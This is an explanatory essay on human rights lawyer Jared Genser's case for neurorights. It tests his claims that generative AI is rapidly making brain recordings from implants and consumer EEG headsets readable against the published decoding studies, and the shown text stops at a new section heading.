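# Jared Genser on AI brain decoding and the urgency of neurorights

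## Who Jared Genser is and what he argues

Jared Genser is a human rights lawyer in Washington. He argues that generative AI, software that produces text and images, is making recordings of the human brain readable so quickly that the law has to protect them now. He runs a law firm, Perseus Strategies, and became known for freeing political prisoners; most of his career has been unrelated to the brain. He has represented prisoners in 30 countries, according to the news magazine Coda Story, and his clients include five Nobel Peace Prize winners. The notes to *Protecting Privacy in Your Brain* (2025), a podcast episode from the digital rights group Electronic Frontier Foundation, also list a technology fellowship at Harvard's Carr-Ryan Center for Human Rights.

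His interest in neurotechnology goes back to a call in about 2020. A Swedish foundation had given the same leadership award to Genser and Rafael Yuste, a neuroscientist at Columbia University, and someone on the award committee thought the two should talk. Genser told Coda Story that the hour-long call "completely transformed" his view of the human rights problems of this century. He told EFF that he knew "very little to nothing" about the field before then.

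Yuste brought an experiment to the call. His team had trained mice to lick from a spout whenever black and white bars appeared on a screen. They used one laser to record which cells in the visual cortex responded, then reactivated those cells with a second laser, and the mice licked as if the bars were there. He says he did not sleep that night because he realized that people would one day be able to do the same to other people.

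The two men later founded the Neurorights Foundation, a nonprofit that campaigns for legal protection of brain activity. Perseus Strategies names Jamie Daves as a third founder. The firm acts as the foundation's outside counsel, with Genser as general counsel. "Rafa of course is the technologist, and I'm the human rights guy," Genser told EFF. In their joint interviews, the most striking scientific claims are often Yuste's. When Genser, a lawyer, describes an experiment, he is passing on what scientists have told him.

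### The devices and the five neurorights

Genser now uses "neurotechnology" to mean devices that record or alter the activity of the brain or the wider nervous system. *International Human Rights Protection Gaps in the Age of Neurotechnology* (Genser, Herrmann and Yuste, 2022) defined it by brain activity alone. *Safeguarding Brain Data* (Genser, Damianos and Yuste, 2024) added the rest of the nervous system, so the term now covers products such as a wristband that picks up nerve signals. Neural data is the information obtained by measuring this activity. A brain-computer interface, or BCI, is a device that links the brain to a computer.

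Two methods of recording brain activity come up often. Electroencephalography (EEG) picks up the brain's electrical signals through electrodes on the scalp. Functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI) uses a scanner too large to wear and tracks blood flow, an indirect measure of brain activity. Most headsets sold to the public use EEG.

Genser also distinguishes implanted devices from wearable ones. Implants require surgery. Familiar examples are cochlear implants and the deep brain stimulators that reduce the tremor of Parkinson's disease. Wearables are caps, headbands, earbuds and wristbands that anyone can buy. His usual example is a meditation headband that sends its recordings to an app and afterwards shows the wearer when they were in a meditative state.

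The word "neurorights" grew out of a 2017 meeting that Yuste organised at Columbia, where 25 experts considered how people might misuse such devices. There are five neurorights. Mental privacy is a person's control over whether others may obtain or decode their neural data. Agency is the freedom to choose one's own actions, which Yuste's mice had lost. Identity is the sense of self, and Genser likes to give the example of a woman with Parkinson's disease who changes from a strong introvert to a strong extrovert when her stimulator is on. Fair access to mental augmentation concerns who gets devices that improve memory or attention, if they come to work well. The last is protection from algorithmic bias. In *It's Time for Neuro-Rights*, Yuste, Genser and Herrmann imagined a hiring program that rejects an applicant because it has misread her brain data.

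The five neurorights are mostly proposals. Genser thinks existing human rights treaties already protect some of them and need fresh interpretation to cover the rest. In their 2022 review, Genser and colleagues judged agency the best protected of the five and identity the worst.

### The argument in five steps

Genser gives the fullest version of his case without Yuste in *Decoding Brain Data*, an episode of Policy Prompt, a podcast from the Centre for International Governance Innovation, a Canadian think tank. The claims below are his, with numbering added.

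1. Generative AI speeds up decoding. A decoder is a program trained to infer from brain recordings what a person hears, sees, intends to say or feels. Genser says that advances in neurotechnology which took five years "a few years back" now take one or two, and he credits generative AI with the difference.

2. What implants can do, wearables will do later. Genser calls this "an axiom of neurotechnology". A speech implant already turns the words that a paralysed woman is trying to say into text, and he expects a wearable that writes out thoughts to reach the market in perhaps three or four years. What remains, as he sees it, is to get a sharp enough signal through the skull.

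3. Companies already hold recordings that future software could read. The maker of the meditation headband has collected a hundred million hours of them, he says. By his estimate software can so far decode only one or two percent of what an EEG recording contains, so customers cannot know what they are giving away. He compares them to the people who took early genetic tests, long before anyone knew how much a sample of DNA would reveal.

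4. The law leaves those recordings largely unprotected. An implant typically needs a licence as a medical device, and its data typically counts as health data. A headband sold for "wellness" escapes both rules, and the user agreement decides what happens to the recordings. Consumer privacy laws list the kinds of data they cover, and outside a few places, among them Colorado, California and Montana, neural data is missing from the list. Genser regards this as an oversight by legislators who did not see the technology coming.

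5. So protection must come now, and mental privacy comes first. By protection Genser means hard law, that is, binding rules that people can enforce against governments and companies. He told EFF that ethical guidelines and self-regulation have their place but are not enough for risks of this size.

The claim about the law describes the present, and anyone can check it against the statutes. The claims about generative AI and about wearables are largely forecasts, and Genser does not do much to support them. He gives no source for the drop from five years to one or two. Calling the move from implants to wearables an axiom is a way of not arguing for it. He does lean on the mice: what scientists can do in a mouse today, he told Policy Prompt, they will be able to do in a chimpanzee and ultimately a human, because a mouse brain is the same thing, "just a lot smaller and less complex". (In his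 retelling Yuste's lasers have become an fMRI scanner and an implanted BCI.)

Much of the urgency depends on those forecasts, because what alarms people is the prospect of a transcript of what customers were thinking while they meditated. If an EEG headband never records enough for software to recover words, its stored recordings could not be turned into that transcript. They would still be sensitive, since Genser says that EEG can already show about half a dozen brain diseases and a dozen mental states such as anger or sadness.

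### Why mental privacy comes first

Genser starts with mental privacy largely for tactical reasons. He told Policy Prompt that everybody understands it "in a 30-second elevator talk", and it does not divide people by party. Montana and California have little in common politically, but both legislatures voted almost unanimously to protect neural data. Genser says 99.9% of the people who hear his explanation want control over their own neural data. He is a campaigner and cites no survey for that figure, but the votes suggest he is right that support is broad.

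Some of Genser's examples are much grimmer than a loss of mental privacy, which he does not call the worst thing neurotechnology could bring. Doctors are starting to treat chronic pain with implants that quiet misfiring neurons. He points out that whoever learns to turn such neurons off also learns to turn them on, and that a dictatorship could one day strap a prisoner into a cap and cause extreme pain at the flip of a switch. He also expects an "unbeatable" lie detector within a few years, and worries that juries would hold it against a defendant who refused to take the test. Later in the same conversation, he conceded that it would not be fully unbeatable, because some liars believe their own lies. He is betting that early wins on privacy will make it possible to work on the other dangers.

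Genser's next concern is discrimination. Long-distance truck drivers already wear headsets that detect fatigue, a use he approves of. But the same EEG recording can reveal epilepsy, and an employer might use a second program to check for it and fire a driver who has it.

Genser still does not want to stop the technology, and he doubts that anyone could. He told Policy Prompt that "the upside potential far outweighs the downside risk". One in three people will have a neurological disease in their lifetime, he says, and doctors can now at best slow these diseases. He expects neurotechnology to bring cures in 20 or 30 years, and he is nearly as enthusiastic about what people might learn about their own minds. But he would be cautious about using it himself. If Apple ever sells earbuds with EEG sensors, he says, he might use them for certain tasks and would otherwise keep them switched off in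 a Faraday box, a container that blocks radio signals.

### How generative AI entered the argument

Much of the case for neurorights is older than the boom in generative AI. In winter 2021, Yuste and colleagues wrote in the journal *Horizons* that it was "only a matter of time" before someone could systematically decode the output of portable brain scanners. They cited progress with fMRI as evidence and discussed AI mainly as a source of bias.

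The review of 6 May 2022 assessed seven United Nations human rights treaties against the five neurorights and found the treaties "ill-equipped". Genser and colleagues wrote that only a small amount of brain data could be meaningfully interpreted at the time, but that scanning "hand in hand with AI algorithms" could later reveal much more. In an opinion piece for the news site Newsroom on 23 September, Genser (2022) wrote that user agreements allowed companies to keep brain scans indefinitely and to sell them, and that the readable share of each scan would only increase. His present argument about stored recordings is similar, but the 2022 argument did not involve generative AI.

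Scholars sometimes credit Genser and Yuste with an August 2023 *Atlantic* article, *The right to not have your mind read*. Andersen (2023) wrote it, and the two men were interviewees, so its wording is not evidence of how they would word their own views. In *Neurorights versus Externalism about Mental Content*, Rainey calls it "Yuste and Genser's Atlantic article", though his own endnote names R. Andersen as the author.

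Generative AI became part of Genser's argument in April 2024, when he and his colleagues predicted in a study of 30 companies' user agreements that it "will accelerate the ability to accurately decode these scans". They also named sharper scans and larger collections of data as causes.

The Coda Story interview is undated but probably took place later in 2024, because Genser mentions Colorado's law, which the governor signed that April, and says that Apple applied for its earbud patent "last year", meaning 2023. He predicts fast and accurate wearable decoding but doesn't mention generative AI. *Protecting Neural Data Privacy*, a viewpoint that Pauzauskie, Genser and Yuste published in the medical journal *JAMA Neurology* on 2 December 2024, doesn't use the phrase either, but it cites two results that rely on generative models. One was a semantic decoder, which recovers the meaning of language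 from fMRI recordings, and the other used an image generator to reconstruct what people were looking at in the scanner.

Genser's list of publications includes "Neurotechnology & Privacy: The Battle for Your Brain Is Here", which Perseus Strategies dates to May/June 2025 and the foundation credits to him alone. In the EFF episode that August, only Yuste mentioned generative AI, which he did repeatedly. He said that the speech implant and an Australian experiment with an EEG cap both relied on it, and that using it to decode speech was becoming "very common practice". Genser talked about hard law and "thought to text", his phrase for turning silent speech or other thoughts into written words.

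Genser makes the claim himself on Policy Prompt. That episode is also undated, but he dates the speech implant, which its makers announced in August 2023, to "about two years ago", so he was probably speaking in the second half of 2025. He says generative AI shortens the wait for new devices and, as it improves, lets companies go back to recordings they made years earlier.

The organisations around him have since made stronger claims. On a page from mid-2025 or later, Perseus Strategies describes decoding with "high (and fast-growing) levels of accuracy" from both implants and wearables, thanks to generative AI. On its home page in 2026, the Neurorights Foundation lists thought-to-text among the capabilities that generative AI is already "unlocking". Genser signed neither text. In April 2024, he and his co-authors wrote only that wearable devices were "beginning to have some of these capabilities".

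## What AI can decode from brain scanners and implants

Genser points to three experiments as evidence that AI is making brain recordings readable. Two used fMRI scanners, and he cites them in the *JAMA Neurology* viewpoint. The third, which he describes on both podcasts, used a speech implant from the laboratory of Edward Chang, a neurosurgeon at the University of California, San Francisco (UCSF).

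The viewpoint slightly overstates what the scanner experiments showed. Pauzauskie and colleagues cite Yu Takagi and Shinji Nishimoto for decoding "mental imagery", but the people in that experiment were looking at photographs. They also cite the semantic decoder for reconstructing "internal language", but its main test used stories that participants were listening to, which are not private in the way their own thoughts are.

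### How the semantic decoder works

Tang, LeBel and colleagues at the University of Texas at Austin built a decoder that turns fMRI scans into running text. They described how it works in *Semantic reconstruction of continuous language from non-invasive brain recordings* (2023).

To train the decoder, each participant lay still in the scanner for about 16 hours and listened to podcasts (Airhart, 2025, *Improved Brain Decoder Holds Promise for Communication in People With Aphasia*). The team used these scans to build an encoding model, which does the reverse of a decoder by predicting how the brain will respond to words. A GPT language model converts the words of a story into numbers that represent their meaning in context. Linear regression then finds the weighted sum of those numbers that best predicts the blood flow in each voxel, the small cube of tissue represented by one point in an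 fMRI image.

To decode a new scan, the program guesses and checks. A language model proposes words that could plausibly come next. (It was GPT-1, an early forerunner of ChatGPT, according to Scientific American's *Advances in Mind-Decoding Technologies Raise Hopes (and Worries)*.) The encoding model predicts the brain's response to each proposal, and the program keeps the few word sequences whose predicted responses best match the scan. It then extends each of them and repeats the comparison, a procedure called a beam search. In symbols, the search looks for the words that score highest on this rule:

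P(words | scan) ∝ P(scan | words) × P(words)

The left side is the probability that the person heard these words, given the scan, and ∝ means "is proportional to". P(scan | words) comes from the encoding model and measures how likely the scan would be if the person had heard these words. P(words) comes from the language model and measures how likely the words are to occur together in English, regardless of the scan.

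The program needs that last term because fMRI is so slow. Blood flow takes around ten seconds to rise and fall after a burst of brain activity, and the narrator of the test story usually gets through 20 or more words in that time. Each image of the brain therefore mixes the traces of many words. Suppose a scan suggests driving and something not yet done. With made-up scores, the program might compare three candidates like this:

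| Candidate | Fit to the scan | Likelihood as English | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| she has not learned to drive yet | 30 | 10 | 300 |
| drive yet learned she not has to | 30 | 0.01 | 0.3 |
| she has not eaten breakfast yet | 2 | 20 | 40 |

The first two candidates contain the same ideas, so the blurred signal barely distinguishes them, and the language model determines the word order. The language model alone would have ranked the candidate about breakfast highest. "I have not learned to drive yet" would get about the same two scores as the version with "she", so the pronoun is mostly a guess.

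In the experiment, a participant heard "I don't have my driver's license yet", and the decoder produced "She has not even started to learn to drive yet".

### How accurate it is, and who can resist it

That sentence illustrates the decoder well, but it is also a lucky result. Tang and colleagues' supplement prints a whole story beside the decoder's output for three participants, and the sentence comes from only one of them. For the same few seconds, another participant's output is about getting a license "so my mom could have me out of the house". The third participant's is about someone who doubts they can walk home and asks a friend to drive.

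All three at least involve getting around by car. A minute earlier, the narrator describes a woman who washes dogs and wants to be a vet, and the decoder produces a man with a PhD who wants to teach a language, an electrical worker, and a teacher at an engineering school. The general topic of jobs and studies is right, but the details are wrong.

UT Austin's announcement, *Brain Activity Decoder Can Reveal Stories in People's Minds*, reports that the decoder's text closely matches the intended meaning about half the time. Someone who had only the output could not tell which parts matched.

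The participants also silently imagined telling stories, and the decoder produced recognizable but hazy versions. This is the closest the scanner work comes to Genser's "thought to text", but the participants were narrating on purpose, at the researchers' request. When a host of Policy Prompt asked Genser how a decoder would cope with a wandering mind, he said Yuste could answer that best, then predicted "literally a transcript of our thoughts in a day". The Texas experiments don't show that a decoder can do this. Scientific American reported that Tang and his adviser, Alexander Huth, decided that decoding people who are not performing a task should be off limits.

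Huth, one of the three main participants, was thrilled that the decoder worked, but once the privacy implications sank in, he remembers thinking, "We can look inside my brain." The team then tested whether the decoder would work on an unwilling person. A decoder trained on one participant produced gibberish from another's scans. Participants could also defeat their own decoder, according to Doctrow's *Brain decoder turns a person's brain activity into words*. When they silently named and pictured animals or told themselves a different story while a recording played, the decoder failed to reproduce what they were hearing.

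### Less training for each new person

Decoding no longer requires as many hours of a person's own scans. Tang and Huth (2024), in *Semantic decoding across participants and stimulus modalities*, reused a decoder trained on someone else. Both people watch the same silent films or hear the same stories in the scanner. Linear regression then predicts activity in each voxel of the first person's brain from the newcomer's voxels, which converts the newcomer's scans into a form the existing decoder can use.

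Tang and Huth tested the method on three people, treating each in turn as the newcomer. They scored the output by how closely its meaning matched the real story. After preparation with 70 minutes of silent film, the output scored 8.3 standard deviations above chance, and with 70 minutes of stories it scored 9.2. A decoder trained on ten hours of the person's own scans reached 15.3. These figures measure how far the results were from chance, not how much of the story was recovered. The full study appeared in *Current Biology* in 2025. Airhart reports that an hour of short films, such as Pixar's, was enough to adapt the decoder, and that participants can still spoil the result by thinking of other things.

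The team wants to help people with aphasia, who often know what they want to say but cannot find the words. In *Mapping and decoding semantic representations in aphasia after stroke* (2025), Tang, Millanski and colleagues transferred decoders to two such patients and recovered the gist of new films and stories.

A newcomer still has to cooperate for an hour in a scanner, but it is now less obvious what they are cooperating with, because someone who agrees to watch cartoons has supplied what a researcher needs to decode language. Tang and Huth, who invented the decoder, pointed this out themselves and called for "new rights and regulations for protecting mental privacy", so they agree with Genser that law is needed. *Seeing Without Seeing* (2026), a review of image decoding, argues more generally that a method that needs less data from a person also reduces what that person must agree to.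 It treats the danger as a future one because all the experiments so far have used volunteers.

Language research in 2026 has stayed fairly close to this design. In *MindAlign* (2026), people looked at pictures and silently described them. The program was trained separately on each person and received the picture as well as the scan. Its output is hard to compare with the Texas results, because a program could guess much of what a person is likely to say from the picture alone.

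Better language models make this sort of problem worse. In The Record's *What brain privacy will look like in the age of neurotech*, the legal scholar Nita Farahany gave the example of a decoder that picks up "close", which lets a language model guess that "the door" comes next. This makes decoding more powerful, as Farahany says, but the same model will also tend to write "door" for somebody who was thinking of closing a bank account. *The Capacity of Thought* (2026), which tested the newer model Llama 3.2 on fMRI decoding, warns that a strong language model can write fluent text without using the brain data at all. In the rule above, P(words) then outweighs P(scan | words). Researchers can catch this by feeding the program scrambled or mismatched scans and checking whether the text gets worse.

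### Pictures from the scanner

Researchers were decoding images long before diffusion models, which create a picture by gradually removing noise. Scientific American traces the work to 2008, when Jack Gallant's group at Berkeley used fMRI to work out which picture from a large set a person had seen. Three years later Nishimoto, then in the same laboratory, reconstructed film clips. Takagi and Nishimoto later used a person's scan to predict the inputs that an existing image generator needs, then used the generator to produce the picture. The results look far more like photographs than the blurry clips of 2011.

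It is harder to tell how much of the picture comes from the brain, because the generator has learned what photographs look like and will fill in a convincing street or face whether or not the scan contained evidence of one. *Overcoming Output Dimension Collapse* (2025), from Yukiyasu Kamitani's laboratory in Japan, lists these learned patterns among the things that shape a reconstruction and advises making claims about recovered content "conservatively".

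The method is getting quicker to use. *Real-time Reconstruction of Human Visual Perception from fMRI* (2026) reports reconstructing images within about ten seconds of a person seeing them, starting from that person's second visit to the scanner.

*Seeing Without Seeing* found that the decoders it compared had all been trained on pictures people actually saw. If one of them reconstructs something a person only imagined, there is no original to check it against, so the person has no outside record to contest the result with. A decoder might even produce content that the person would sincerely deny having imagined.

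Genser told Policy Prompt that a prototype is "starting to be able to decode images" from dreams. He may be referring to Kamitani's dream study from about 2012, which recovered the broad subject matter of dreams but not the images themselves.

### The speech implants

Genser's favourite example is a woman who could not speak after a stroke. On Policy Prompt he said Chang's implant gave her "thought to text" at about 85 words a minute with 95% accuracy. He told EFF the speed was 80 words a minute, with the same accuracy.

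Genser gets the speed about right but overstates the accuracy. *From deep brain stimulation to brain–computer interfaces*, a review of implants, reports that the 2023 *Nature* paper found a median of 78 words a minute with a word error rate of 25%. The word error rate counts wrong, missing and extra words as a share of the words the person meant to say, so roughly one word in four went wrong, compared with one in twenty by Genser's figure. His co-founder, Yuste (2025), correctly puts the precision of the UCSF implant close to 74% in *Breakthroughs in Decoding Speech Have Medical Potential but Raise Privacy Concerns*.

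A team at the University of California, Davis reached 97.5% accuracy with a different implant in a different patient, a man with ALS, a disease that destroys the nerves controlling the muscles. *A Lost Voice Regained* gives his average speed as 31.6 words a minute. Genser seems to have combined the speed of one implant with roughly the accuracy of another.

"Thought to text" is also imprecise, because the woman was trying to speak and the electrodes picked up the commands her brain was sending to her mouth and throat. The Davis implant works the same way, as *An accurate and rapidly calibrating speech neuroprosthesis* describes in detail. Four arrays of 64 electrodes each record from the part of the cortex that controls movement. Every 80 milliseconds, a program estimates which phoneme, or speech sound, the man is attempting. A series of language models turns the phonemes into words, and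 at the end of the sentence a synthetic version of his old voice reads them out.

The 2026 MIT essay *Superintelligence, Superintimate* compares this to repairing a broken wire between intention and action, and says that the patient's private thoughts "remain untouched". A Stanford study from August 2025 makes that hard to accept. Its four paralysed participants also had electrodes in the motor cortex, but they only imagined saying sentences, and the decoder could still pick out many of the words.

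Yuste summarises the result as 125,000 imagined words detected with 74% precision. The decoder could choose from a vocabulary of 125,000 words, and 74% was its best result. The Record's *As scientists show they can read inner speech, brain implant ‘pioneers’ fight* gives word error rates from 26% to 54%, so at worst the decoder got more than half the words wrong.

| Implant | What the person did | Vocabulary | Words a minute | Word error rate |
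|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stanford, 2023 | tried to speak | 125,000 | 62 | 23.8% |
| UCSF, 2023 | tried to speak, silently | about 1,000 | 78 | 25% |
| UC Davis, 2024 | tried to speak | 125,000 | 31.6 | 2.5% |
| Stanford, 2025 | imagined speaking | 125,000 | not given | 26–54% |

The Stanford team also looked for inner speech that participants had not been asked to produce. When participants silently counted shapes on a screen, the decoder could pick up some of the numbers. This is better evidence for Genser's worry than the example he uses, because the participants were not trying to communicate.

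The team tried two safeguards. They trained a decoder of attempted speech to treat inner speech as silence. For people who prefer to communicate by inner speech, they kept the decoder locked until the user imagined the password "chitty chitty bang bang", which it recognised more than 98% of the time. The password controls what the software writes out, but the electrodes keep recording while the decoder is locked.

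### Has generative AI sped up the work?

Genser says that advances that used to take five years now take one or two. Farahany has a similar impression. She told The Record that whenever someone says a capability is five or ten years away, some leap follows within months.

The implant results seem to support this. Stanford's 2023 device was 3.4 times as fast as the previous record. About a year later, the Davis team cut the error rate for a vocabulary of the same size from 23.8% to 2.5%. Much of this very quick progress came from hardware. *A high-performance speech neuroprosthesis*, the Stanford paper, says its high-resolution recordings made the result possible. The Davis team placed its electrodes differently. The review of implants credits better recording coverage and long-term stability as well as better decoding.

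AI was important to both the Stanford and UCSF implants. Each used a recurrent neural network, a type of program for handling sequences, to turn brain signals into probable phonemes. But such networks were in wide use long before the boom in generative AI. Yuste told EFF that Chang's implant relied on generative AI, a description that best fits the language model that assembles the words.

The semantic decoder depends more on generative AI, since it could not work without a language model. But the dates don't fit Genser's argument well. Tang first saw the decoder produce recognizable text in May 2020, with GPT-1, two and a half years before ChatGPT came out. In July 2026, *The Capacity of Thought* still used the 2023 method as its main benchmark. The biggest practical gain in between, cutting training from 16 hours to one, came from linear regression and other people's scans.

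Image reconstruction is Genser's strongest example. The improvement from blurry clips to convincing photographs came largely from image generators that other people had built for other purposes and that brain researchers could readily adopt. Part of the improvement, however, is only in how good the pictures look.

Researchers still lack enough recordings. *Optimizing fMRI Data Acquisition for Decoding Natural Speech with Limited Participants* (2025) found that scanning each person for longer helped more than scanning more people, at least with eight participants and 13.5 hours each. At Meta, d’Ascoli, Bel and colleagues found in *Towards decoding individual words from non-invasive brain recordings* (2025) that decoding from outside the skull improved steadily with more data and depended heavily on the recording device. *Cephalonauts One* (2026), released in October to help address the shortage,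 contains many hours of speech scans per person. Researchers also have no pretrained models for fMRI as mature as the powerful ones they can build on for text and audio.

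## What AI can decode from consumer headsets and stored recordings

Few people will ever have a brain implant, so Genser's case for urgent laws depends mostly on wearables. He says that a headset can already turn thoughts into text, though slowly and with many mistakes, and that a much better one is only a few years away. His figures vary between interviews.

| | Coda Story | EFF | Policy Prompt |
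|---|---|---|---|
| Wearable thought-to-text today | no figure | 10–15 words a minute, 40–50% accurate | 15–20 words a minute, about 40% accurate |
| Forecast | 75–80 words a minute at 90% "within the next few years" | perfected in three or four years | on the market in three or four years |
| Share of EEG data that software can decode | no figure | "maybe 1%" | 1–2% |
| Data a headset collects | no figure | "gigabytes to terabytes" | 5–50 megabytes an hour |

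The Coda Story forecast is the boldest. Chang's speech implant got about one word in four wrong, so a wearable with 90% accuracy would outperform the implant Genser expects it to match.

### Where the 40% comes from

Genser told Policy Prompt that the 40% came from a prototype in Australia. He didn't name it, but the details Yuste gave on the EFF podcast (December 2023, an EEG cap, generative AI) fit DeWave, a program from the University of Technology Sydney. *DeWave* (Duan, Zhou and colleagues, 2023) reported a score of 41.35 on BLEU-1, a measure of word overlap used to grade machine translation.

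BLEU-1 is roughly the percentage of words in the output that also occur in the correct text, in any order. If the correct sentence is "the dog bit the man" and the program writes "the man bit the dog", it scores 100. A score of 41 therefore doesn't mean that 41% of the text was decoded correctly, and common words such as "the" and "of" can account for much of it.

The volunteers read film reviews and Wikipedia sentences on a screen, without trying to say anything even silently, while a cap with 128 electrodes recorded their brain activity and an eye tracker recorded where they looked. DeWave used the eye tracking to divide the brain recording into words, and without it the score fell to 20.5. The paper's experiments used only this reading data, which Duan and colleagues say does not fully match the idea of "silent speech". Yuste, however, told EFF that the Australian team had decoded inner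 speech, and described a video of someone mentally ordering a cappuccino.

A worse problem is that the test gave DeWave the correct previous word before each guess. This is called teacher forcing, and it is normal in training, but a real headset would have no correct words to supply. One of the film reviews mentions "the Tinseltown assembly line". DeWave handles long words in pieces, so it produced "seltown" after the test had supplied "Tin".

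In *Are EEG-to-Text Models Working?*, Jo, Yang and colleagues (2024) compared how DeWave's predecessor performed on brain recordings and on random numbers. It scored 39.3 on real EEG and 39.7 when they trained and tested it on noise. It also produced "seltown" from noise. Without teacher forcing, both scores dropped to about 14. Given real EEG from someone reading a lukewarm film review, the program produced "He was elected to the United States House of Representatives in 1946." DeWave's first author, Yiqun Duan, co-wrote the paper.

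Zhang, Bao and colleagues (2026), in *Is EEG-to-Text Feasible in Real-World Scenarios?*, later ran the same check on DeWave itself, which scored 41.25 with EEG and 41.62 with noise. The 40% figure is therefore not evidence that DeWave decoded anything from the brain. Jo and colleagues had published their test more than a year before Genser quoted the 40% figure on the two podcasts. His figure of 10 to 20 words a minute must come from another source, because Duan and colleagues scored only the overlap between texts.

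### Speaking aloud and typing

Genser told EFF that a Japanese study was also "decoding thought to text". This is almost certainly *Scaling Law in Neural Data* by Sato, Tomeoka and colleagues (2024), which Yuste cites elsewhere. One man read novels, dialogues and text-based games aloud for 175 hours over 48 days, with 128 electrodes on his head. A program used five seconds of his EEG to try to pick the matching audio clip from 512 options. It was right 48.5% of the time, compared with 0.2% for guessing.

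This result is much sounder than DeWave's, but the man was speaking. In *Mental privacy*, Szoszkiewicz and Yuste correctly describe the clips as "spoken phrases". Mouth movements produce muscle signals that leak into EEG, so Sato and colleagues measured those signals separately, subtracted them and trained the program to ignore any that remained. The program also needed a list that contained the right answer. d'Ascoli and colleagues object that this limits the method's practical use, since nobody has such a list for a person's thoughts. When Sato's team tried to rebuild the man's voice from the EEG, the words were hard to make out.

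In *Brain-to-Text Decoding*, Lévy, Zhang and colleagues at Meta (2025) compared EEG with magnetoencephalography (MEG), which measures the faint magnetic fields that the brain's currents produce. They recorded the brain activity of 35 volunteers, using EEG or MEG, as the volunteers memorised short Spanish sentences and typed them without seeing the result. The decoding program got 32% of characters wrong with MEG and 67% with EEG. The version later published in *Nature Neuroscience* gives 29% and 65%, according to The Decoder.

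Even the best EEG examples are poor. The Spanish for "the processor executes the instruction" came out as "las corrida perita la instruccion", which is nonsense apart from the last two words. Yuste wrote in August 2025 that several studies, "including one by Meta", had demonstrated "effective language decoding with EEG caps". If he meant this study, Lévy and colleagues disagree with him, since they wrote that their EEG decoding "rarely leads to comprehensible text".

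The best result of 2026 also came from Meta and used only MEG. Zhang, Levy and colleagues (2026), in *Accurate Decoding of Natural Sentences from Non-Invasive Brain Recordings*, recorded nine people for ten hours each as they typed. Their program got 61% of words right on average and 78% for the best typist. Meta's *From Brain Waves to Words* (2026) reports 8% for other non-invasive methods. Generative AI contributed a lot, since the team fine-tuned a large language model on the brain data and used AI agents to improve the decoding code. The result supports Genser's claim about the pace of progress far better than DeWave does.

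Meta's first version also passed the kind of test that DeWave failed. *Removing Timing Shortcuts* replaced the MEG recordings with synthetic signals, and accuracy on characters fell from 37% to 6.5%, not far above chance. (The full title is *Removing Timing Shortcuts Improves Non-Invasive Brain-to-Text* (2026).)

But the scanner fills a room, according to The Next Web's *Meta’s AI reads typed sentences from the brain, no surgery required* (2026), and the program learns from people typing. When the first version got a letter wrong, it tended to choose a neighbouring key, which suggests that it relied mainly on signals for finger movements, which don't accompany most private thoughts.

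### Silent thought

Research on silent thought is much further behind. *Decoding non-invasive brain activity with novel deep-learning approaches* (2025) reports that attempts to decode inner speech from EEG or MEG mostly did no better than chance.

Zhang, Bao and colleagues did find a weak trace of language in recordings of two volunteers silently recalling sentences they had just read. The volunteers recalled some sentences 16 times, and recordings of the same sentence were slightly more alike than recordings of different ones. In *Decoding silent reading from non-invasive EEG*, Jain (2026) recorded one person reading silently for 49 hours, using 19 dry electrodes, a setup closer to a consumer headset. The program could narrow down which word was on the screen better than chance. Part of its accuracy depended on electrodes near the visual areas of the brain, so some of the signal it used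 probably came from seeing the word.

People can already write with EEG if they cooperate with the device. *Pisanie myślami przyspieszyło bez operacji. Naukowcy pokazali potencjał AI* (Łysoń, 2026) describes a Rutgers University system in which the user selects from options on a screen and a language model narrows the choices. The University of Florida's *Thinking Out Loud* (2026) reports a portable device that recognises imagined handwriting one character at a time.

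The product closest to Genser's forecast is a beanie from the Californian start-up Sabi. eWeek's *Silicon Valley Startup Debuts Brain-Reading Wearable Beanie* reports that the beanie has 70,000 to 100,000 EEG sensors and should turn inner speech into text at about 30 words a minute. Sabi planned to start selling it in 2026, but according to ChannelNews' *‘Mind-Reading’ Hat Can To Turn Thoughts Into Text, Claims Startup*, nobody had independently tested it.

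### What the skull does to the signal

Genser told Policy Prompt that wearables will match implants because it is "just a question of getting through the skull". The skull is a good reason to doubt this prediction, because bone conducts electricity poorly, which weakens and blurs the brain's signals. Each scalp electrode picks up the combined activity of a large patch of cortex, whereas the most precise implants can record individual neurons. Muscles also add noise, and Long (2025) notes in *GenAI is Quietly Revolutionizing Brain-Computer Interfaces* that even a blink disturbs the recording.

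Better software can separate more of the blended signal, but not all of it. If two patterns of brain activity produce the same voltages on the scalp, no program can use the EEG to tell them apart. Extra electrodes help only up to a point, because electrodes close together record almost the same thing. Nobody knows the most that EEG-to-text could recover, but Zhang, Bao and colleagues, who are optimistic about it, accept that the amount of noise sets "a theoretical upper bound".

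So Genser's rule probably holds for simple tasks, such as choosing between a few options or detecting a drowsy driver. For fluent speech, a wearable would probably need a different sensor. Magnetic fields pass through bone with little distortion, which helps explain why MEG did so much better than EEG. The Decoder reports that Meta's team is looking to portable MEG sensors that work at room temperature, and that half the usual number of sensors gave nearly the full performance. If companies could make such sensors cheap enough and get them to work outside a magnetically shielded room, Genser's rule would look much more plausible.

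Meta's prototype wristband also avoids the skull. As Szoszkiewicz and Yuste explain, it detects the nerve signals that tell muscles to move. Genser says it can decode "thought to text". It might work very well for typing, but it cannot pick up a thought that the brain never turns into a command to the hand.

Apple's 2023 patent application describes earbuds with EEG sensors. Genser infers that Apple must be thinking about thought-to-text, though he admits the company hasn't said so. The application is little evidence that the earbuds can decode speech. Earbuds might manage silently mouthed words first, because the ears are close to the jaw muscles. *AESSI* (2026) presents an around-ear interface for silent speech that needs no recalibration on the day of use. Inoue, Sato and colleagues (2025) at Araya, the Tokyo company behind the 175-hour study, combined EEG with muscle signals in *A Silent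 Speech Decoding System from EEG and EMG with Heterogenous Electrode Configurations*. They identified 95.3% of silently spoken words in healthy people.

### Moods and illnesses

Genser's claim that EEG can reveal moods and illnesses is better supported. Szoszkiewicz and Yuste write that consumer headsets can decode attention, relaxation and six basic emotions: happiness, sadness, anger, fear, disgust and surprise. That makes eight states, compared with Genser's dozen. They call the accuracy "satisfactory" but say it varies considerably between people.

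Doctors use EEG to help diagnose epilepsy, the disease in Genser's truck driver example. Szoszkiewicz and Yuste take this as evidence that consumer devices could reveal medical information too. They may be right, but a hospital typically uses about 20 or more electrodes and has a specialist read the result. Even then, some people with epilepsy have a normal recording. An employer who screened drivers with a headband would miss some cases and wrongly flag other drivers, who could lose their jobs because the technology is immature.

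### Decoding the Muse archive later

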